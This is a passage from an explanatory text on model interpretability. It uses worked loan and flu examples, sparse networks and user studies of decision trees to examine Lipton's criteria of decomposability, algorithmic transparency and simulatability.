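Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, found that additive models were significantly less accurate than models that permit interactions. They proposed adding terms for a small number of selected pairs of features. With many pairs, the model would be too hard to read, because even eight features form 28 pairs, and each pair of numerical features needs a surface instead of a curve.

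The loan rule shows what happens to the reading. Using 1 and 0 as before, we can write its decision exactly as

approve = 1 − missed + missed × guarantor

A guarantor raises the result from 0 to 1 for an applicant with a missed payment and changes nothing for everyone else. A guarantor therefore has no single effect, and the reader has to look at both features together.

The separate terms also become harder to interpret. Suppose the lender's form records "no guarantor" instead of "guarantor". The same rule is now

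approve = 1 − missed × no guarantor

A missed payment has a separate weight of −1 in the first version and no separate weight in the second, though both formulas give the same decision for every applicant. A reader who compared only the separate weights would conclude that one lender penalises missed payments as such and the other doesn't.

### A weight that changes sign

Even without interaction terms, a feature's weight can depend on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. The following invented numbers show how this can happen with age alone.

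| Group | Vaccinated | Flu among vaccinated | Not vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 1,000 young people | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In each age group, vaccinated people get flu half as often as unvaccinated people. In the whole population, vaccinated people get it more often, because most of them are old and old people are ten times as likely to catch it.

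A linear model whose only feature is vaccination reproduces the bottom row:

flu rate in % = 5.6 + 2.6 × vaccinated

If we add age and fit the model again by least squares, which minimises the squared errors, the result is

flu rate in % = 2.9 − 5.5 × vaccinated + 13.5 × old

The weight on vaccination has gone from +2.6 to −5.5, even though the people and outcomes are the same. Neither weight is a mistake. An insurer who knows only whether a customer is vaccinated should expect more flu among the vaccinated, and +2.6 measures how much more. This doesn't mean that the vaccine causes flu. A weight describes what a feature adds once the model has accounted for its other features, so it has no meaning apart from them.

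The second model has a fault of its own. It predicts a flu rate of −2.6% for vaccinated young people, which is impossible. Vaccination goes with a drop of ten percentage points among the old and one point among the young, and −5.5 fits neither group. On this scale, age and vaccination interact. If the link function is a logarithm, however, contributions multiply instead of adding, and a model with no interaction term fits all four groups exactly:

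flu rate = 2% × (½ if vaccinated) × (10 if old)

Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on the scale the analyst chose. This version is the easiest to explain, since vaccination halves the rate at any age. Adding another missing feature, such as immunodeficiency, could change the weight again, so the weight doesn't prove what the vaccine does.

This is a serious limit on decomposability. Each part of the first model has an intuitive explanation, and the model meets the criterion as well as any model could, yet the most natural explanation of its only weight is false. An additive model has the same problem, because each curve is fitted alongside whatever other curves the analyst included.

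### Inputs that nobody can name

The vaccination model at least has inputs that everyone recognises. A model with anonymous columns such as "V17" doesn't, often because someone removed the names for privacy. Lipton's criterion also rules out some models with highly engineered features, which are calculated from the original data and may not correspond to anything a reader would recognise.

In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used Swiss administrative data to learn decision trees that assign unemployed people to training programmes. They wanted the assignments to be statistically independent of sensitive attributes such as gender. Dropping gender from the data isn't enough, because other features correlate with it, so they first transformed those features to remove the dependence. The tree then splits on transformed values, which the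 researchers acknowledge makes it harder to interpret. To address this, they translate the tree's parameters back into the original features.

Suppose the transformation replaced past earnings with a person's rank among people of the same sex. The question "Rank above 60%?" would then set one earnings threshold for men and another for women, even though it looks neutral. Translating the tree back into the original features makes it longer, but it reveals the two thresholds, which a caseworker or a court would want to know about.

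### Features that a network learns

Engineered features are at least computed by a procedure that somebody wrote, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. The last layer of an image classifier is typically a linear model whose inputs are the outputs of the layers before it. If a linear model is decomposable, one might hope to understand at least this last step.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the learned features of a trained network and replaces its last layer with a sparse one. In a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the original layer used 2,048 features for each class. The sparse layer used only about 20 to 30, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

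Sparsity matters here because a reader will look only at the largest weights. In a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, the ordinary last layer was right 91.5% of the time with all its features but only 53.1% of the time with its five most heavily weighted ones, barely better than guessing. An explanation that named only those five would have left out nearly everything that made the layer work. The sparse layer was right 90.4% of the time, whether it used all its features or only its top five.

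The researchers then tested people on the online platform Mechanical Turk. In each task, annotators saw visualisations of five features that the network used to recognise one class, together with their weights, but weren't told what the class was. They chose which of three photographs best matched it, and an answer counted as correct if the network gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over 1,000 tasks, annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one. Guessing would score 33.3%.

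Both layers drew on the same learned features, so the gain came from which features they used and how heavily. The gain is good evidence that people can get useful information from the parts of a sparse layer, but weaker evidence that they understood those parts. An annotator who sees a feathery texture in a visualisation and picks the photograph with feathers has matched two pictures, and may never have used the weights. More than a third of the answers were also wrong, even though there were only three options.

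Wong and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualisations for standard image networks are often hard to interpret, so their main paper shows ones from networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. These networks tend to have more natural-looking features, but they are less accurate, at about 60% with the sparse layer.

Another experiment tested more directly what the features meant. Annotators saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, said whether the photographs shared a pattern, and described it in their own words. They found a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer. The researchers then checked some of the descriptions by editing images. This is a stronger test than whether a description sounds right, because the description has to predict the result of the edit. After the researchers added a chain-link fence to a photograph,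 the network with the sparse layer classified it as a baseball player.

Reading features also exposed a fault in a text classifier that developers had retrained to stop treating words for religions and nationalities as signs of abuse. Those words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted as evidence against abuse, so the network had apparently learned the opposite bias. Adding "christianity" to abusive comments that the sparse version had detected caused it to miss 74.4% of them. The original version missed 62.2% of the same comments.

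Even so, the sparse layer makes only the last step decomposable. Each of its inputs comes from a long, unexplained calculation in the earlier layers. People infer what a feature means from the examples that activate it most, but the feature may also respond to something that none of those examples contain.

One alternative is to choose the concepts first and train the network to recognise them. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot that chooses its next action from a camera image. A language model proposed concepts relevant to the task, such as whether a door is open, and a second model, which can read images, labelled every training image yes or no for each concept. The researchers then trained a layer to estimate these labels and a decision tree to choose the action from the estimates. If the robot picks a wrong action because it misjudged whether the door was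 open, an operator can correct that one estimate and the tree recomputes the action.

This gives the tree's inputs names, but the names may not describe them accurately. The labels came from a model and may be wrong. The concept layer was also trained to produce values that help predict the right action, so a value labelled "door open" might carry other useful information about the scene. Correcting a value shows that the tree uses it, but not that the value measures what its label says.

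### Networks trained with few connections

A more ambitious approach is to give meaning to the parts inside the network. In ordinary networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that such a network approximates a much larger one with few connections, and so has to fit many concepts into too few neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this mixing of concepts in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

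The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they pruned the network to the smallest "circuit" that could still do it, freezing all other neurons and components at their average values. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that performed equally well overall.

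Some parts have clear meanings. In the quotation-mark circuit, one component detects quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step uses the first component to find the opening mark, then copies the second component's value to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the complete network did start to close nested lists wrongly when they were long. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

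These are the best results here for meaningful parts in a neural network, but they come from favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often still spread across several components that also do other things. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

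*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained similar networks on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse networks have smaller circuits. But some components had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the complete network. For example, one component distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the complete network its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Pruning could also extract a circuit for a nonsense task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when". This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 components, compared with about ten for choosing the correct pronoun.

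A component's role depends on the other components, just as a weight in the vaccination example depends on the other features, so removing most of the network can change what the remaining parts mean. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. The pruning in these tests also set components to zero instead of to their averages, which Drori suspects made the circuits less faithful.

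Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning and tested single weights in the complete network. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured

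recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored where the rule applies − original error) / (error without the weight − original error)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the network's error from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.341, recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. Without this second check, a rule that covers nearly all the text would pass automatically. To count, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of the text, while restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to hold up reliably on ten new samples.

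| Network | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse network, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary network, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, though at least 85% of the surviving weights still failed the test. Some of them may have a meaning the test can't capture, because the rules describe only nearby words and can't easily express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. The rules that passed also explain less than Lipton asked for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

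The choice of part matters for ordinary networks too. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with one class of its neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. So whole neurons may be usable parts even where single weights are not, although a short list of active neurons still has to be interpreted.

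### How researchers test for meaning

Lipton gave no procedure for deciding whether an explanation is intuitive, and Virgolin and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had prescribed one. In the survey questions that weren't about simulation, they treated a formula's variables as its parts, asking whether the formula is bounded, always defined, ever zero or ever negative as one variable moves through an interval and the others stay fixed.

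One survey question was about 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. The sine is negative when x is above zero, and a negative number has no real square root, so the formula is bounded but not always defined. Answering the question takes some insight into how the parts work, beyond putting in numbers. But x doesn't stand for anything, so the question doesn't test whether the formula's inputs mean something to the reader. And because the researchers pooled these answers with the simulation answers, the survey has no separate result for decomposability.

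Labelling is the other common method, and studies vary widely in who or what does it. Gao and colleagues labelled components themselves and checked the labels by changing the components' values. Wong and colleagues used untrained annotators, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model. Pass rates depend partly on the labeller. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, changing the language model shifted the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same.

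When a model has ordinary inputs, an expert in the field is the natural person to label its parts, because they can say what each feature measures and whether its weight or curve makes sense. A doctor who saw the weight of +2.6 on vaccination would rightly object that the vaccine doesn't cause flu. The weight still describes the data correctly, so the objection is a reason to ask which feature is missing.

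## What does algorithmic transparency require of the learning procedure?

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the procedure that produced a model, whereas simulatability and decomposability are properties of the finished model. He gives the example of linear models, noting that we understand the shape of their error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

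Lipton added that the proof covers datasets nobody has seen yet. This matters to a lender that refits its scoring formula every night on the latest repayments, with nobody checking the result. Deep learning works well in practice, but he saw no way to guarantee in advance that it would work on a new problem. He also noted that "humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency", so a lender that replaced its loan officers with a neural network would not lose any algorithmic transparency.

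### One weight and its error surface

Suppose we fit the line y = wx to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) by least squares. The sum of the squared errors is

E(w) = (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² = 5(w − 1.6)² + 0.2

The error surface is the graph of this quantity against the weights. With one weight, it is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 1.6. The error there is 0.2 rather than zero because no line through the origin passes through both points.

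The parabola is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A convex surface has no dips that are lower than their surroundings but higher than the lowest point elsewhere.

Gradient descent starts from some weight and repeatedly steps downhill, moving further where the slope is steeper. The slope here is 10w − 16, so with a step size of 0.05 each step gives

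new w = w − 0.05 × (10w − 16) = 0.5w + 0.8

Starting from 0, the weight goes to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Each step halves the distance to 1.6, so the weight converges to 1.6 from any starting point.

The proof depends on the step size. At 0.2, the weight alternates between 0 and 3.2 forever, and with larger steps it moves further from the answer each time. A step size that is safe for one dataset may be unsafe for the next. If someone records x in smaller units, so that the points become (10, 2) and (20, 3), a step size of 0.05 multiplies the distance from the answer by 49 at every step. To guarantee convergence on unseen data, the procedure must therefore set the step size from the data or solve for the weight directly. The direct solution is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x², which is 8/5 for the original points.

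Now suppose the nightly update adds the point (3, 9). The best weight becomes 35/14 = 2.5, and training will find it just as reliably, even if the 9 was a typing error for 5 and the weight should have been about 1.64. The lender is guaranteed only the best fit to whatever data arrive. The misleading weight of +2.6 on vaccination was also a unique least-squares solution.

### When a linear model has no unique solution

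Even for linear models, the claim of uniqueness needs conditions. For least squares, no feature may be an exact combination of the others and the constant, a fault known as perfect collinearity. Suppose the lender's data have a column "missed" and also a column "clean", which is 1 whenever "missed" is 0. The loan rule's score then has many equivalent forms, including

score = 1 − missed + guarantor

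score = clean + guarantor

score = 11 − 11 × missed − 10 × clean + guarantor

In the last form, a clean record appears to lower the score by ten points. The forms agree only while the two columns remain exact opposites. If a clerk leaves both at 0 for an applicant without a guarantor, the scores are 1, 0 and 11. The error surface is still convex, but its minimum is a flat valley instead of a single point, so where gradient descent stops depends on where it started. A linear model with more weights than training examples always has this problem.

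Near-collinearity leaves the solution unique but can make it useless to a reader, because a tiny change in one measurement can reverse the signs of the weights. Suppose we fit y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to two examples with outputs 2 and 3, where x₁ is 1 and then 2, and x₂ is 1 and then 2.01. The unique solution is w₁ = 102 and w₂ = −100. If the second value of x₂ is 1.99 instead, the solution is w₁ = −98 and w₂ = 100.

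Logistic regression needs a different condition as well. Its training looks for the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. Suppose the lender's past decisions follow the loan rule exactly, and consider the sum

k × (½ − missed + guarantor)

This is positive for everyone the lender approved and negative for everyone it refused. The model gives each recorded decision a probability of at least 73% with k = 2, 99.3% with k = 10 and 99.995% with k = 20. Larger weights always fit better, so no best weights exist, and the weights the software reports depend on when it stopped. This happens exactly when a simple rule of this form explains every decision, and statisticians call such data perfectly separable.

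The usual remedy for both problems is to add a penalty, such as a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty discourages large weights and gives the surface a single lowest point. But the solution then depends on λ, which somebody has to choose. In the one-weight example, the solution is 8/(5 + λ), which is 1.6 without a penalty and 1 when λ is 3.

### Adding a second layer

A two-layer linear network with one unit per layer multiplies its input by u and then by v. It can represent exactly the same lines as before, with w = uv, but the error surface is now

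E(u, v) = 5(uv − 1.6)² + 0.2

Every pair of weights whose product is 1.6 reaches the minimum, including 1 and 1.6, 2 and 0.8, and −4 and −0.4. These networks are predictively equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Which pair training finds therefore doesn't matter for prediction, but u can't be interpreted on its own because its value depends on that pair.

The surface also has a point where the slope is zero but that is not a minimum. At u = v = 0 the error is 13. Moving to u = v = 0.1 lowers it to 12.84, while moving to u = 0.1 and v = −0.1 raises it to 13.16. Gradient descent never moves if it starts at this point, and with small steps it also converges to it from u = 1 and v = −1. A random start will almost certainly avoid this point.

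Other traps are harder to avoid. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit in modern networks, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we fit y = max(0, wx) to the same two points, the model predicts zero for both whenever w is negative, so the error is 13 and the error surface is flat for all negative w. Training that starts at w = −1 stays there, even though the model has only one weight.

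### What is now proved about neural networks

Ten years after Lipton's paper, mathematicians can prove that training settles for many kinds of network, but not that it generally settles on a good fit. One reason is that finding the best fit can be extremely hard. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, defines the task as deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a given threshold, for given data and a given network layout. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in 2021 that this can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Their proof needs only two layers of units that output plain weighted sums, like the network with u and v but with many more units.

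Small networks can be hard to train too. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites Blum and Rivest's classic proof that training a network with two hidden threshold neurons and one output is NP-hard. The paper itself proves that finding the network with the fewest hidden neurons for a job is NP-hard even with a single input. According to *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026), Goel and colleagues showed in 2021 that fitting ReLU networks is NP-hard even without hidden neurons.

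These results are about finding the exact best fit on the hardest datasets, so they don't show that ordinary training does badly on ordinary data. *Why ReLU?* (2026) also lists fast algorithms for networks with restricted structure. But Lipton's guarantee was supposed to cover every dataset in advance, and no fast procedure can offer that for the networks in these results unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

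Convergence to a point where the slope is zero is much easier to prove. The proof in Mu and Klabjan (2026), *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, covers feedforward networks of any width and depth, on any data and from any starting point. It requires smooth units, which excludes the ReLU but includes smoothed versions of it, and a step size recalculated from the current weights and error. For a network with L layers, the upper limit on the smallest squared slope found in T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/L). Cutting this limit to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many steps with two layers and 10,000 times as many with four.

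The slope can vanish while the fit is still poor. The network with u and v meets the theorem's assumptions. If it starts at u = v = 0, the theorem holds from the first step, with a slope of zero, but the error is 13. The slope may also fade while the weights grow forever, as in logistic regression on separable data. Mu and Klabjan seem to have observed this when they trained a two-layer network to classify images. Its error levelled off above that of deeper networks, and its weights were still growing after 1,000 passes through the data.

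Most practitioners use faster variants of gradient descent, especially Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, prove for Adam and ten other methods that the weights themselves converge to a point of zero slope. The proof assumes very smooth units, slopes calculated from all the data, steps that shrink on a schedule, and weights that stay bounded. The image network's growing weights suggest that the last assumption can fail. Ibragimov and Jentzen also cite an earlier result that Adam can fail to converge even on simple convex problems with one variable. A linear model trained with Adam therefore doesn't automatically have the guarantee Lipton described.

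Some proofs show that training reaches the lowest possible error, but they assume much more. As Mu and Klabjan explain in their review, many of them concern networks that are extremely wide compared with the number of training examples. The weights of such a network barely move from their starting values, and it behaves much like a linear model with fixed features. The proofs therefore rely largely on making the network resemble a model whose training we already understood. They don't explain how ordinary networks learn their own features.

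*Convergence of Adam in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) claims that Adam converges to the global minimum under four conditions, which it describes as realistic. One is that after some time no unit switches on or off for any training example, which a practitioner can't check before training. Another is that a path connects any two of the minima that training could reach without the error rising much above the global minimum. Since the path includes the minima, this condition assumes that none of them has an error much above the global minimum.

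*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) claims that the error almost always falls exponentially towards zero. This result assumes infinitely small steps, whereas real training takes finite steps, which can diverge after a mere change of units. The error can also reach zero only if the network can fit every example, which the line y = wx couldn't do with two points. By contrast, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) reports that training does not converge to the lowest achievable error for the deep networks it studies, and relates such failures to local minima that are worse than the global one. These papers can all be right because their assumptions differ, but a lender would have to know which assumptions its own network meets.

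### From training to prediction to disclosure

Many surveys kept the term "algorithmic transparency" but applied it to prediction instead of training. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did this, arguing that because people understand a linear model's error surface, they can understand how the model will act in every situation. This doesn't follow, because the error surface in our example, 5(w − 1.6)² + 0.2, relates the weight w to the error on two training points and doesn't include the input x. To work out what the model will do with a new input, one needs only the formula 1.6x.

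Belle and Papantonis switch between judging the prediction procedure and judging the training procedure. They count nearest-neighbour models as algorithmically transparent because the prediction procedure is clear, but exclude neural networks because the training objective is elusive and training only approximates its solution. Yet a neural network's prediction procedure is just as definite, and a basic nearest-neighbour model has almost no training to judge.

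In their January 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues require the mathematical process from input to output to be "fully open" to scrutiny. They mean models that rest on clear mathematical principles, but a neural network with published weights would also fit the wording. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) is closer to the original definition, requiring only that people can investigate the training mathematically. This is too weak to exclude neural networks, whose training Mu and Klabjan investigate mathematically. *Greybox XAI* (2022) wrongly describes six model families as "always algorithmically transparent", including logistic regression, which has no solution on separable data without a penalty.

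In policy writing, "algorithmic transparency" usually means that an organisation tells the public that it uses an algorithm, what for, and perhaps with what data. Three imaginary lenders show how much this differs from the technical meaning.

| Lender | Does training have a proven, unique result? | Who can retrace a decision? | Does the public know about the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a linear score by least squares, with no collinear features, and keeps it secret | Yes | Only the lender | No |
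| Publishes a large neural network with all its weights | No | Anyone with a computer and the applicant's data | Yes |
| Announces that it copies its decision on the most similar past customer, but keeps the records confidential | There is almost nothing to train | Only the lender | Yes, in outline |

An engineer who has to automate retraining needs the first guarantee. It is of little use to a refused applicant who wants to retrace the decision, or to a journalist who wants to find out whether the lender uses an algorithm. A company that calls its system algorithmically transparent could mean any of these three things.

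### Do the criteria form levels?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues proposed a nesting with algorithmic transparency at the lowest level, while *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* puts it at the top. Lipton's discussion of heavily engineered features is a useful test of both orderings. He cites his earlier work with Kale and Wetzel on hospital records, in which linear models had to give up decomposability to approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step. The linear model has a training guarantee that the network lacks, but it no longer uses inputs that a doctor would recognise.

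This refutes the malware survey's order, because the linear model has algorithmic transparency without decomposability. It doesn't refute the 2019 order, which allows a model to reach only the lowest level. A defender of that order could add that the network isn't decomposable either, since its individual weights have no clear meaning, so it ranks below the linear model. There is a trade-off only if decomposability comes in degrees and the network's recognisable inputs count towards it.

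A better counterexample is a model that is simulatable and decomposable but has no training guarantee. Suppose a lender sets

loan limit = max(0, 0.5 × income − 8 × late payments)

Anyone can calculate this, and each part has a plain meaning. But the formula is a single ReLU unit, so training can get stuck on a flat part of the error surface, as it did with max(0, wx). The loan rule is a simpler example if a manager wrote it, because then no learning procedure produced it.

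Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that both models are algorithmically transparent in their sense, since anyone who can work through a calculation can follow either model from input to output. This would preserve the lowest level of their nesting but no longer address Lipton's question about training. The formula 1.6x is equally easy to follow whether it came from least squares or from training u and v and multiplying them. Only the first procedure has a unique solution, and the formula doesn't show which one the lender used.

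Simulatability can also conflict with algorithmic transparency. To make a linear model with 1,000 features simulatable, an analyst might allow only ten non-zero weights. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten features, too many to try, and the restriction makes the problem non-convex. With two features and only one allowed, for example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are permitted, but their midpoint, (½, ½), is not, because it uses both features. The lasso, a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, keeps the problem convex and sets many weights to zero, but it doesn't guarantee the best ten features. Finding the best small decision tree is difficult for a similar reason, since it also requires choosing among a vast number of separate structures.

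## How do small decision trees fare on the three criteria?

Small decision trees are probably the model family most likely to meet all of Lipton's criteria. Participants in Slack's study simulated trees better than either of the other models, and a node such as "Missed a payment?" needs no explanation. But a reader who can easily follow one path may still know little about the rest of the tree, and finding the best small tree is hard for the learning algorithm.

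### One path or the whole tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested both kinds of reading in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). They drew eleven trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects. Their respondents were data-mining researchers, other IT specialists and informatics students in Slovenia and Croatia. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions, most of which belonged to four tasks.

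| Task | What respondents did | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Follow a described animal to its leaf | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which facts about an animal would have to change for the tree to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a whole class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find the unusual property that separates a few members of a class from the rest | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

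Classifying an animal requires following only one path through the tree, and almost everyone did it correctly. Respondents had to scan most of the tree to find an unusual property, and more than a quarter of their answers were wrong. This task also separated the groups most clearly, with data-mining experts getting 89% right and students 64%. The validation task is a partial exception, because it also concerns more than one animal but people did well on it. However, it was a yes-or-no question, so guessers would often have been right, and a reader who has found the leaf for amphibians can read the conditions above it.

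Piltaver's respondents scored far higher on classification than the 77% that Slack's participants achieved with trees. Slack's participants were ordinary adults working with lettered inputs. Piltaver's respondents mostly had degrees in computing or were studying for one, knew the animals, and had to answer a test question correctly before each task. The 97.6% therefore shows what trained people can do with a tree about a familiar subject, and a lender shouldn't expect its customers to do as well.

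Piltaver and colleagues also measured which features of a tree slow people down. Question depth, which is how far down the tree the reader has to go to find the answer, had the strongest effect. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16, but didn't affect accuracy. The number of leaves mattered less, and hardly at all when the answer was near the root.

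When respondents instead rated how easy each whole tree was to comprehend, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. These figures are rough because there were only eleven trees, but they fit Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability. Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures that account for the length or branching of each path, but neither matched the ratings better than the number of leaves did.

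The way a tree was drawn also affected how comprehensible respondents found it. They compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that the second was much more comprehensible. On average, they preferred a diagram to indented text by 2.31 points, four leaves to ten by 1.92, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. They preferred having the shorter branches on the left, so that the simplest cases come first, to a random order by 0.56. These results are opinions, each based on one pair of trees, and respondents had spent the rest of the survey looking at the preferred style of diagram. Still, printing a ten-leaf tree as text may reduce its comprehensibility as much as pruning it to four leaves would increase it.

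A tree may not be the best way to present its own rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with decision tables and two kinds of written rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. For the loan rule, the table would have lines for "no missed payment", "missed payment, guarantor" and "missed payment, no guarantor". The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements against the model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

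This is consistent with the good results for trees, since Piltaver and colleagues compared trees only with other trees. But it suggests that the branching diagram helps understanding less than its popularity implies. Tables, however, take up a lot of space when many conditions matter only in some cases.

### Where the size limits come from

Researchers often limit a tree to depth 3 or 4, or say that people can handle five to nine conditions. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) attributes that range to work by the psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000). Feldman studied how people learn concepts, and measured a concept's complexity by the length of the shortest equivalent logical formula. The loan rule has a complexity of two, because "missed and not guarantor" mentions two facts.

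This measure differs from the depth of a tree. Depth can overstate it, because a path that tests whether income is above 10,000, then 20,000, then 30,000 has three tests, but if all three are true, they reduce to the single condition that income is above 30,000. Depth can also understate it. A tree of depth 4 can have 16 leaves, and if half of them are refusals, a full description of who is refused a loan can require up to eight paths of four conditions each, or 32 conditions. A depth limit of 4 therefore keeps the rule for each leaf below Feldman's range, but not necessarily the description of the whole tree.

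Nemecek and colleagues chose depth 4 for their trees because a tree of that depth fits on a sheet of A4 paper, and deeper trees would split the data into groups too small to train further models on. These reasons are sensible, but neither is a finding about how well people understand trees of that depth.

The experiments give no better support for a depth limit of 3. Piltaver's respondents classified animals just as accurately when they had to go down seven levels as when they had to go down one, though they took longer. A full tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, well within the range those respondents handled. Slack's participants did make more mistakes as paths grew longer, but the increase was gradual. A depth limit is best treated as a limit on the reader's time, and it should depend on who the reader is.

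### What a node means

Small decision trees seem strongest on decomposability, because one can read every node aloud. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives a typical example, a credit tree trained on simulated data. The tree refuses customers who already have a loan from the bank or have a balance below 10,354.5. It gives the rest a loan if they are older than 26.5.

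Only customers with no loan and a high balance reach the last node, so it doesn't mean that the bank favours everyone over 26. A 50-year-old with a small balance gets no benefit from being 50. The nodes above the last node define the group it applies to, even though its own text is complete.

The same answer to a question can even shift the prediction in opposite directions, depending on which group reaches that question. On the invented flu data, a tree whose only question is "Vaccinated?" predicts more flu for the vaccinated. If the root splits by age and the same question follows on each side, the tree predicts less flu for the vaccinated in both age groups.

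Trees have an advantage over linear models here. In the linear model, the weight on vaccination also changed sign when age was added, but nothing next to the weight explains the change. Anyone looking at the tree can see that the age question comes first.

The thresholds in the nodes are harder to defend under Lipton's criterion, which requires an intuitive explanation of each parameter. Learning algorithms usually place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data, so 26.5 probably means only that the customers on either side were 26 and 27. Saying that the training data happened to divide best at that point is a weak explanation.

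Leaves also need careful reading, because a one-word prediction doesn't show how reliable it is. Nemecek and colleagues trained a tree on COMPAS, a dataset about whether American defendants reoffend within two years. One leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend. On new cases this prediction was right only 60% of the time, so a judge who treated it as a rule would be wrong about four in ten of these defendants.

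Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such leaves. On another dataset, Nemecek and colleagues compared two trees with similar overall accuracy, one from the standard algorithm and one from a method that maximises the accuracy of the worst leaf. The worst leaf had an accuracy of 57.1% in the standard tree and 86.5% in the other. A simpler remedy is to print each leaf's record next to its prediction. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, note that developers can store information from training with the tree. Piltaver's respondents preferred diagrams that showed the mix of classes in each node.

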